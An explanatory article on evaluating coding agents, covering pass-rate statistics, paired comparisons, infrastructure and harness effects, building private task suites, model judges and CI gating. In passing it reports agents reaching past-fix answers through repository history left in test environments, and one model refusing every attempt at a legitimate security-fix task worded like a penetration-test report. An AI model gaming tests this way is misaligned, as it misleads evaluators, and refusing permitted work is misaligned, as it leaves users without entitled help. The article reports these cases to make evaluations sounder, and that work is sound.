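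Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold.

A company's work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have automatic graders. The human times come from people new to the task, so an employee who knows the codebase might do a "two-hour" task much faster. In METR's earlier study, the same model's horizon was much shorter when maintainers judged its patches than when automated tests did.

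The gap may be larger on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam derived those estimates from a general capability index rather than from METR's measurements of the same models. But results from Epoch AI also suggest a larger gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for employees.

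An agent may be reliable enough to work unattended on some tasks that are as long as its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If a company's own tests showed that the agent always completed the company's library updates, their length alone would be no reason to supervise them.

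### The margin of error on a pass rate

To work out the margin of error, score each passed task as 1 and each failed task as 0. If a randomly chosen task has probability $p$ of passing, the variance of one result is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an agent passes 75 of 100 tasks, its score is 75% with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 66.5% to 83.5%. Halving the width of this interval requires four times as many tasks.

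This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. That suits a company that wants to predict how the agent will do on next year's bugs. It also means that rerunning the same tasks is no substitute for writing new ones.

Suppose a company has 20 tasks, runs each five times and gets 75 passes out of 100 trials. If it treats the trials as 100 independent tasks, it will calculate a standard error of 4.3 points. But if the agent always passes 15 of the tasks and always fails the other 5, the repeats have added no information. The company has only 20 independent results, so the standard error is 9.7 points.

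Usually repeats help a little. Let $x$ be the agent's true success rate on a task, which varies from task to task, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of its results when it repeats that task. With $K$ trials per task, Miller's decomposition gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

Running more trials per task reduces only the second term, the variance between trials of the same task. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one trial per task, two trials reduce the score's total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of trials can reduce it by more than two thirds.

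Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* averages three attempts per task on each of its three benchmarks. One of these, Terminal-Bench 4.1, has 66 tasks. If success rates varied across those tasks as in Miller's example, the standard error of the benchmark score would be 4.6 points. Treating the 198 attempts as independent would understate it at 3.6 points, the standard error expected from unlimited attempts at the same 66 tasks.

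The decomposition also explains why the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured understates the uncertainty. Devstral-2 scored 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between identical runs. The standard error of a single run is 2.2 points because it also includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs would reduce it only to about 1.9 points.

Tasks may also be related to each other. If 30 of a company's 100 tasks come from one payment service and the agent misunderstands how that service works, it may fail all 30 for the same reason. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error for such groups. If $d_j$ is the result on task $j$ minus the overall score, then

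$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{j\in g} d_j\Big)^{2}}.$$

The inner sum adds up the differences within group $g$. These largely cancel out when the group's results are mixed, but when its tasks tend to pass or fail together, the sum grows and the standard error increases. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, adjusting for this grouping tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Coding suites may need a larger or smaller correction, depending on how much the tasks in a group have in common.

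### Comparing two versions task by task

Suppose the company updates its agent and reruns its 100 tasks. The old version passed 80 and the new one passes 75. If the company treats these as two unrelated scores, their standard errors are 4.0 and 4.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{4.0^2+4.3^2}\approx 5.9 \text{ points}.$$

This ignores that both versions attempted the same tasks. If 72 tasks passed both times and 17 failed both times, those 89 don't help show which version is better. Of the other 11, 8 newly fail and 3 newly pass. Miller's paired method takes the difference on each task (−1, 0 or +1) and calculates the standard error of those differences, which here is 3.3 points. Because both versions tend to find the same tasks hard, pairing removes much of the variation without requiring more runs.

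With only 11 changed results, an exact test is more trustworthy than a standard error. If the two versions were equally good, each changed task would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. There are $2^{11}=2{,}048$ possible sequences of 11 tosses. The number with at least eight heads is

$$\binom{11}{8}+\binom{11}{9}+\binom{11}{10}+\binom{11}{11}=165+55+11+1=232.$$

Counting splits at least as lopsided in the other direction doubles this to 464, and 464/2,048 is about 0.23. Two equally good versions would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time. This calculation is an exact McNemar test, and 0.23 is its $p$-value.

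So the 5-point drop is weak evidence that the update did harm. To be significant at the usual 5% threshold, the 11 changed tasks would have had to split at least 10 to 1. But the result is not evidence that the update is safe, since the true drop could plausibly be more than 10 points, given the paired standard error. On a suite of 1,000 tasks with 80 new failures and 30 new passes, the same 5-point drop would be very hard to explain by chance.

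Eleven changed outcomes are not unusual for an agent that has stayed the same. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents, a slightly larger share of outcomes typically changed. A CI gate that blocked any update that produced a few new failures would therefore raise many false alarms.

Running each version several times gives a clearer answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the whole suite's score from run to run, and $\delta$ the difference the company wants to detect. The company needs roughly $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% threshold. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. At that $\sigma$, the company needs 9 runs of each version to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. A suite of 100 similar tasks would have a $\sigma$ of about 3.4 points,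 so detecting a 5-point drop would take seven or eight runs of each version.

Comparing agents on a single task takes many more runs. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main comparison, results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six agent-model pairings. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and distinguishing the agents reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

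### Machines, time limits and harnesses

Extra runs average out chance, but they can't correct a test setup that favours one agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes one such problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's test system treated these figures as strict limits and shut down any container that exceeded them, even briefly. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

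Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from the strict limits to no limits at all. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points. Relaxing the limits to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Relaxing them further cut errors by only 1.6 points more but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before.

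In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing many Python packages. Under strict resource limits, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. Resource limits can therefore change which model scores highest, even if every model runs on the same machine.

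The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed allowance and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops it. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources removed most of the errors without making the tasks noticeably easier. A company testing its own agent can more simply copy the limits of the machines the agent will use in production.

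Time limits can also affect scores, although Anthropic gives no figure for their effect. Its engineers have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when its servers are busy. They haven't measured this formally, but running a suite on several days and at different hours would help average out the effect.

Some tasks may not run at all. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The full score could lie anywhere within a 4.6-point range, depending on how the models would have done on the other 23. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard differences below 3 points unless they know the setups matched.

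The agent harness can have a much larger effect than the machine. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two models in both nano-agent, their own minimal harness, and R2E-Gym, a harness with more features:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

The two models score about the same in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may explain why it did slightly better there. These scores are averages of ten runs, and identical runs varied by only a few points, so chance can't explain Devstral-2's drop of nearly 29 points from nano-agent to R2E-Gym.

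Devstral-2 did poorly in R2E-Gym partly because it was inconsistent. At temperature zero, it solved an average of 35.4% of tasks per attempt, but it solved 60.3% at least once in five attempts. If a filter had always picked a successful attempt when there was one, five attempts in R2E-Gym would have done almost as well as one attempt in nano-agent.

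## Building a suite from one's own code

Even a precise score on a well-built benchmark measures only how an agent performs on other people's code. In 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported results on public tasks and on a separate set from private commercial codebases. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks, solving 23.1% to Claude's 22.7%, but behind on the private ones, solving 14.9% to Claude's 17.8%. OpenAI has since judged about 30% of the public tasks broken, so the size of the drop in scores from public to private tasks is doubtful.

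Newer benchmarks also disagree with each other. On DeepSWE, four models scored within 0.9 points of one another. When Vrdoljak and colleagues tested the same four on tasks written by Toptal's engineers, the scores spanned 34.8 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth of seven models instead of third. The two benchmarks use different harnesses and scoring rules, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a company's own setup will differ from both. According to a customer story from Anthropic, the makers of the coding agent Cursor wrote their own tests after public scores stopped matching developers' reactions to new models.

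### What a public index is good for

A public index is a quick way to cut a long list of candidates down to three or four worth testing. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes one that ranks combinations of model, harness and settings. Version 2.1, from November 2026, is the plain average of three benchmark scores:

| Component | Tasks | What the agent does | Score for one attempt |
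|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes open-source code | 0 if it fails a blocker, otherwise 70–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes technical jobs by typing commands | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about how a codebase works | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

A company that wants its bugs fixed will care most about FrontierCode, which makes up a third of the Artificial Analysis index. Two agents with the same overall score can have very different FrontierCode scores, so Artificial Analysis advises reading the index alongside the separate scores. The index's cost figures leave out supervision.

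The index can't track progress over long periods. It has had eight versions since May 2026, and its code-writing component has changed from SWE-Bench Pro tasks to DeepSWE and then to FrontierCode, so scores from May and November measure different things.

### Choosing tasks and restoring the code

A company already has most of the material for its own suite. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks that developers run by hand before a release, then going through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the problems that hurt users most. Merged pull requests are convenient because each contains a working solution and often tests.

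Past failures of the current agent are worth including, but they are a biased sample. If the company picks thirty jobs because the current agent failed them, a new agent that is no better overall will probably look better on those thirty. Rerunning the current agent removes the part of this bias that comes from bad luck, but the jobs still concentrate on that agent's particular weaknesses. Mixing in ordinary jobs, in roughly the proportions the company sees them, gives a fairer comparison.

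Some candidate tasks will turn out to be unusable. One team samples 10% more tasks than it needs because agents' attempts expose defects that earlier filters missed (AI Engineer, 2026).

For each task, the evaluation harness restores the repository to the commit just before the fix and removes the later history. It must also install the packages the old code needs. Vrdoljak and colleagues store these packages in the task's container, which has no internet access. They keep the reference solution and hidden tests in a folder that the agent's user account can't open.

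### Writing the instruction

Everything the grader checks should be in the instruction or reasonably easy to discover in the repository. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of breaking this rule on the SWE-Milestone benchmark. Where the tests depended on a name or file path that agents could neither read nor infer, the affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. Across four other benchmarks, such gaps affected a third or more of the tasks when the instructions were release notes or summaries written by a language model. They were almost absent when people had screened the tasks or written the instructions to match the tests.

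Cuadron and Gupta had a language model write instructions from the tests, the commit messages and the linked issues, but never showed it the human fix. The model had to name any public functions the tests used and otherwise describe behaviour without prescribing an implementation. They still rewrote 22.7% of the instructions after a later review.

Complete instructions are less realistic, though. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) compared real requests to coding agents with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests gave only the problem and at most a little context, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. Rewriting the benchmark tasks in the style of real requests lowered success rates by 6.4 points on average and could change the ranking. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the change made a significant difference, but including steps to reproduce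 the bug had no measurable effect.

A company that tests with such short requests has to make the grader accept any sensible reading of them. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent follows recipes from experts to write tests that suit each submitted solution. A small company can get much of the benefit by testing what users would notice, without requiring particular names or wording. Anthropic's rule for clarity is that two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt passed.

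### Checking the task itself

Before scoring any agent, the company confirms that the reference solution passes and the untouched code fails. Vrdoljak and colleagues apply this test to each criterion that earns points, since a criterion the old code already meets would give an agent credit for doing nothing. Regression checks, which confirm that existing features still work, already pass on the old code, so they can be blockers or gates but shouldn't earn points.

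A passing reference solution proves that somebody who knew the answer could do the task, but not that anyone could do it from the instruction alone. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had two models try the tasks without the answer. When both failed a task, two models checked its instruction for missing requirements. In one in five of the tasks that Cuadron and Gupta kept, both models had failed in all 16 attempts. They considered these tasks hard but fair because the reference solution passed and neither reviewer found a missing requirement, though the reviewers may have overlooked some.

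### When the agent should do nothing or ask

A suite made only of bugs to fix rewards an agent that always edits something. Similarly, testing web search only on questions that needed a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so Anthropic added questions that the model should answer from what it already knew.

For the login page, the company could file the same bug report against code that already contains the fix. The agent passes if it leaves the code alone and explains that the bug is gone. The company would usually check a task by confirming that the untouched code fails. Here the untouched code has to pass, so the company needs to confirm that the grader rejects a deliberately unnecessary patch.

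Another task might ask the agent to lock accounts after too many wrong passwords, without saying how many. If the number appears nowhere in the repository, the agent should ask. The evaluation harness can supply a colleague's answer, "five", and the tests then check that the right password fails after five wrong ones. Other tasks need complete instructions and no reply to questions, so that an agent that always stops to ask will fail them.

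The grader has to check whether the agent asks about missing requirements and what it does with the answers. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues, each of whom knew only some of the requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, were given complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but didn't complete a larger share of the assignments.

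### Trials, graders and transcripts

Each trial should start in a fresh environment. Leftover files can make several trials fail for the same reason or help the agent succeed. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

Automated tests should grade whatever a program can check. Anthropic advises against requiring particular steps, because agents find valid methods that the task's author didn't expect. However, a sample task in its guide, fixing a login bug, requires the agent to use tools for reading files, editing and running tests. The guide includes these checks to show the range of possible graders, but an agent that fixed the bug with shell commands alone would fail them. A step is worth grading when it matters in itself, such as sending a password to an outside server.

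Then somebody has to read transcripts, including some from trials that passed, to check that the failures seem fair and that the agent solved the problem when it passed.

### Calibrating a model judge

Some requirements, such as keeping the password rules in one place, are hard to check with a test. If a language model judges them, the company has to check how closely the model's verdicts match those of its own developers. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. A developer can decide the unknown cases, but the company should count them, because a judge that gives accurate verdicts only on easy patches saves little work.

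Suppose developers have graded 50 patches on one criterion, accepting 40 and rejecting 10. The judge accepts 38 of the 40 good patches and 6 of the 10 bad ones. It agrees with the developers on 42 of 50 patches, or 84%, which sounds respectable. But a judge that accepted everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

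$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The developers accept 80% of patches and the judge 88%, so $p_e = 0.80\times0.88+0.20\times0.12 = 0.728$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84-0.728}{1-0.728} \approx 0.41.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The separate error rates for good and bad patches are more useful. This judge rejects 5% of good patches and accepts 60% of bad ones, so the company can't rely on it to catch bad patches to a login page. Two developers should also grade the same patches independently, because the company can't expect the judge to agree with them more than they agree with each other. If the company rewords the criterion to improve the judge, it needs new patches to measure the improvement.

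Asking the judge several times makes its verdicts steadier. If each vote were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But a judge that misunderstands a criterion will repeat the mistake in every vote. Artificial Analysis takes five votes per criterion on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, and reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria to get more consistent verdicts. For Senior SWE-Bench, Ehrenberg (2026) describes using a panel of different models, which are less likely to share a misunderstanding.

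### The login bug as a complete task

Here is a specification for the login task, written for people to read, with the tests themselves in separate files:

```yaml
id: login-empty-password
change_class: authentication
code: commit before the developer's fix, later history removed
instruction: |
  Anyone can get into a customer's account by leaving the
  password empty. Make every login route refuse an empty or
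  missing password with status 401, and record an auth_blocked
  event in the security log. Keep the password rules in one
  place. Add a test for the bug and don't edit existing tests.
environment:
  services: [website, mobile API, database, security log]
  data: 500 invented customers
  network: model service only
  limits: same memory and time as in production
blockers:
  - empty and missing passwords get status 401 on both services
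  - correct passwords still work on both services
  - the log has an auth_blocked event for each refused login
  - existing tests pass and are unchanged
  - the agent's new test fails on the old code
  - customer records match their original checksums
judged_blocker:
  question: Are the password rules defined in only one place?
  answers: ["yes", "no", "unknown"]
  if_unknown: a developer decides
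control_patches:
  must_pass:
    - the developer's fix
    - a valid fix in a different function
  must_fail:
    - untouched code
    - a fix for the website only
    - a second copy of the password routine
    - code that refuses every login
    - code that refuses only the username in the test
trials: 5
```

Status 401 is the standard web code for a refused login. Checking for it lets the agent word the error message itself, so "Enter your password" and "Password required" both pass. The instruction uses the phrase "every login route" without naming the mobile app, which the agent can find in the repository. It also omits that correct passwords must keep working and customer records must survive, because any developer would assume both. The harness should compare the checksums before running the login tests, since a successful login may update a customer's record.

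The wording of a security task can affect whether a model completes it. The web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) has its own suite, in which Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a penetration-test report, apparently because it treated the request itself as a security problem. Fable 5.1 fixed every finding in the same report. If the company receives such reports from outside security researchers, it should add a second version of the login task written in that style.

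### How many tasks are enough

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Suppose a company has 30 tasks, and a new harness solves 10 that the old one failed and fails 1 that the old one solved. The exact test for paired results gives a $p$-value of about 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. If a later update breaks 3 tasks and fixes 1, the score falls by almost 7 points, but the $p$-value is 0.63, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

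Small suites also tend to miss rare failures. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 4% chance of passing 30 tasks in a row, so a perfect score barely rules out a failure rate of one in ten. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence takes about 300 tasks without a failure. If the 30 tasks are split evenly across five change classes, each class has only six. Thirty tasks can be enough to show that a new harness is much better than the old one, but they are too few to justify letting the agent merge login fixes without review.

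### Databricks' benchmark

The software company Databricks built a suite from its own codebase, which has millions of lines in more than ten languages. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues described it in July 2026 in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*. They chose recent, human-written pull requests that had good tests and changed only a few modules. They rewrote each description to give the goal and constraints without the solution, held back the tests, and reviewed every task by hand. Some of the original tests required an exact piece of text, so the team rewrote them to check behaviour.

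A few early scores looked too good. The transcripts showed that agents could recover the original fix from the repository's history, so the team cut the working copy off from the repository during each run. Attempts were graded only by tests. Gaba and colleagues rejected language-model judges because, in their experience, such judges reward answers that sound right.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks at $1.94 per task. Sonnet 5 cost about 1.7 times less per token but used 1.9 times as many tokens, so it cost more per task, $2.09, and it completed only 81%. Including the cost of failed attempts, each completed task cost about $2.23 with Opus and $2.58 with Sonnet. The open model GLM 5.2 cost $1.28 per task, and its completion rate was statistically tied with that of Opus. Running the same model in a simple harness called Pi instead of Claude Code or Codex sometimes cut the cost by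 more than half without lowering quality, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much context per turn.

Based on these results, Databricks decided to send more of its engineers' work to cheaper models by default. The engineers had been using the most expensive models for nearly everything, although about a quarter of their requests were simple and 60% were of medium difficulty. The cost differences are large enough to support that decision. The six-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is harder to judge, because Gaba and colleagues don't give the number of tasks. Databricks also sells software that routes requests between models, so it benefits if customers conclude that they need several.

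The research institute imec also found little difference in quality between harnesses on its own coding tasks. Across two models, three harnesses solved 44 to 53% of the tasks, a difference of two or three tasks. Some public comparisons show much larger gaps, so a company can't assume its own harnesses will perform alike.

### Real-SWE and what ten tasks can establish

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks from private production codebases licensed from companies. One task is to repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax authority's service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent also has to report settled sales to the authority and show both parties' VAT numbers on European invoices. The instruction is one paragraph long, and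 the agent has to find the details in the code and the connected services.

Specific Labs ran eight pairings of model and harness eight times on each task, for 640 runs in total, or 80 per pairing:

| Model and harness | Runs passed, of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
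| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

Eight runs of one task give much less information than eight different tasks, so the 640 runs make the benchmark look bigger than it is. Fable 5.1's standard error is between 5.4 points, if all ten tasks are equally hard for it, and 15.4 points, if it always passes some and always fails the rest. Its 95% margin is therefore between 11 and 30 points either way. Even with 100 tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues found that the choice of tasks added far more uncertainty than rerunning them, with margins two to ten times wider for a different set of tasks than for another run of the same ones.

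Comparing two agents task by task helps, but having only ten tasks limits what the comparison can show. Fable's lead over Astra is four runs, which could all come from a single task. Even its 18-run lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could come from three tasks. By a simple sign test, one agent has to beat another on at least nine of the ten tasks for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so the order of agents in the middle of the table means very little.

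Ten tasks can be enough to show that an agent is far from reliable on a kind of work. If Fable 5.1 could solve 90% of such tasks, it would have about a one in 7,000 chance of solving four or fewer out of ten. This result applies only to work like the ten tasks, which Specific Labs chose for their complexity. Ten tasks can also reveal particular failures, such as charging tax to an exempt customer, which a company can then check for in its own tests.

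Databricks and Specific Labs both built their suites from private code, but Opus 4.8 completed 87% of Databricks' tasks, while Fable 5.1, a newer model, completed 39% of those in Specific Labs' Real-SWE. Databricks chose self-contained changes, while Specific Labs chose work that can span several services. Another company can't tell from either score how an agent would do on its own code, but it can check which suite's tasks are more like its backlog.

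### Realism, upkeep and comparability

Realistic tasks take a lot of work to build. Lu and colleagues report more than 40 hours per task for FrontierCode. At that rate, a suite of 30 would take over 1,200 hours, more than half a year of one person's time. Databricks' method presumably takes much less time because the solutions and most of the tests already exist, but it favours tidy changes with good tests. Bugs in poorly tested code rarely make it into such a suite, and those may be the ones an agent handles worst. A sensible compromise is to take most tasks from merged changes and build the more time-consuming ones for the few kinds of work where a mistake would do the most harm.

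The suite also needs an owner. Anthropic found that a dedicated team should run the infrastructure, while the people who know the product should write most of the tasks. As the company changes its frameworks and policies, old tasks stop resembling current work, but replacing them makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Running the current agent on both the old and new tasks shows how much of a change in score comes from the suite. If the company has saved every patch, it can also correct a grader and rescore old attempts without running the agents again. Artificial Analysis did this with its saved output when Terminal-Bench fixed its graders in version 4.1.

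Fresh tasks may become harder to find. Databricks excluded changes written entirely by AI, and the supply of other changes will shrink as agents do more of the work. A company could accept an agent's merged patch as a reference solution, but the tests might then favor the model that wrote the patch. It could instead pay developers to write new tasks from scratch, as Toptal does.

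## Running the suite in continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) can test a coding agent's work or the agent itself. When the agent proposes a login fix, CI runs the application's tests on that fix. When the company gives the agent a new model, prompt, tool or permission, the application hasn't changed, so its tests have nothing new to check. The company has to run its evaluation suite on the updated agent and compare the results with the old version's. (SWE-CI, despite its name, is a benchmark in which Chen and colleagues test agents, and not a way of running a suite.)

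In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without this second kind of test. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source agent harness, with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The latest releases used over 70% more tokens per task than the earliest ones but did not solve significantly more tasks. One release, published a day after its predecessor, solved the same 26% of tasks with 52% more tokens. Every regression they traced had passed the project's automated checks.

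The share of solved tasks also varied between releases, from 23% to 39%, but much of that may be chance. Two runs of the same release gave different results on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 percentage points.

### What triggers a run

Small changes can have large effects that are hard to predict. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) describes trying to get an agent to use a particular command-line tool when upgrading projects. A tip in the documentation had no effect in any run. A warning that the agent's own approach would break the build made it use the tool in all five runs. Switching the tool's output to JSON raised a configuration score from 72 to the maximum of 85, but the closely related JSONL format used 2.6 times as many tokens and gave worse results. These experiments are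 small, but they are a good reason to trigger the suite whenever certain files change, instead of asking the author whether the change is risky.

In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, developers decide which pull requests to benchmark. According to *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026), a developer adds a label to a pull request that might affect the agent. The system then builds that version, publishes it under its own version number, benchmarks it, and posts a link to the results on the pull request. This saves money on harmless changes, but a change that does affect the agent isn't benchmarked if nobody thinks to label it.

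Neither method detects changes made outside the company's repository. A vendor can update a hosted model, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that most command-line agents update themselves or press users to update them. The company therefore also needs to run the suite on a schedule.

Replaying stored model replies is cheaper than running the agent. The programmer Simon Willison found in 2025 that the tests for VS Code's Copilot Chat used stored replies, so they give the same result every time. Such tests can show that the harness still handles a known reply correctly, but not how the model will respond to a new prompt.

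### One run from start to finish

A course from Anthropic includes a complete workflow for testing changes to Claude Code, with an invented pull request as its example. An insurer's agent reads standing instructions from `CLAUDE.md`, including one not to log the full contents of requests and responses, because they can contain personal data. The pull request deletes that instruction to shorten the file. The deletion looks safe because another check already keeps fields tagged as personal data out of the logs.

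GitHub runs the suite when a pull request changes `CLAUDE.md`, the agent's other configuration, or the suite itself. It also runs the suite every night at 2 a.m.

For each task, the workflow copies the code as it stood before the original change. It deletes the suite from that copy so that the agent won't find the checks for its own work, then adds the new configuration, which contains the agent's instructions. The agent may only read files, edit them and run the project's tests.

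One task is to add logging to a page that shows the status of an insurance claim. Without the line deleted from `CLAUDE.md`, the agent logs the whole response, including a free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. The check for tagged fields passes because nobody tagged that one. Another check fails because it finds the response in the log. Four of the five checks pass, but the task fails and the gate blocks the merge. The reviewer can see the log entry that caused the failure, and the line goes back into the file.

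The workflow installs the newest version of Claude Code each time and doesn't specify a model, so the task might fail because of an update rather than the deleted line. For a pull request, the company should *pin* (fix the exact version of) the model, harness, tools, container, resource limits, graders and anything else it isn't testing. A separate nightly run can use the newest versions to show what an update would do.

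Pinning should cover any language model that acts as a judge. If the vendor updates the judge, scores can fall even though the agent hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human labels as a fixed reference to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades.

Switching models usually changes the harness too. Kasper explains that VS Code gives Claude and GPT models different editing tools, and that even successive Claude models get different system prompts. Testing a new model with the old model's prompt could make it look worse than it is, so the company should test the new model with its own harness and then pin the versions of both.

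For each trial, the company should store the versions, transcript, patch, grader results, cost and reason the run ended. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a regression in their own coding agent that left little trace in its final answers. The harness sometimes crashed when it ran several tools at once, which the stored transcripts and reasons for stopping revealed. Transcripts can contain passwords, which the company should remove before saving the transcripts.

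Finally, the gate needs to distinguish a worse agent from a broken test system. *Catacomb* (2026), an open-source tool for testing changes to Claude Code agents, returns exit code 0 to CI if it finds no regression, 1 for a regression and 2 for an operational error. A run that fails because a package server is down should not count against the agent. The company should still keep a tally of such errors, because the crash in Podivilov and colleagues' harness could easily have been mistaken for one.

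### A small set, a nightly set and a full suite

Running the full suite on every change would be slow and expensive, so companies usually divide it into tiers. The example plan below assumes $2 per trial, about what Databricks paid per task with Claude Opus 4.8.

| When | What runs | Trials | Cost | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each change to the agent | 10 tasks, once each | 10 | $20 | CI warns the reviewer or blocks the merge |
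| Every night | 50 tasks, once each | 50 | $100 | Maintainers get an alert |
| Before a release or model switch | 150 tasks, five times each, on the old and new versions | 1,500 | $3,000 | The old version stays |

If each trial takes five minutes and 50 run at once, the full suite takes two and a half hours.

The smallest tier can cost much less. *Eval as CI* (Bob, 2026) describes one with three tests for the open-source agent gptme: print a greeting, find the 100th prime number, and fix a small error in a Fibonacci program. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a run takes under 90 seconds and costs 2 to 5 cents, or about $2.50 a month for 50 pull requests. These tests run only when a change modifies folders that affect the agent's behaviour. A larger suite of more than 100 tests runs daily.

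These tests would catch an agent that can no longer edit files, but probably not one that has become slightly worse at fixing login bugs. They can also miss regressions because they use a cheap model. Liu and Han found that a harness can help one model and hurt another, so a change that passes with Haiku might still harm an agent that uses a larger model.

Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, recommend another kind of small test, the *behavioural evaluation*, which checks a single action, such as whether the agent runs a validator after editing a build file. When one fails, engineers can tell which action went wrong, which they can't learn from a three-point drop in a benchmark score. Mullen and Gunderman reserve strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution and judge complex tasks by their outcome, because agents can find other valid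 ways to do them.

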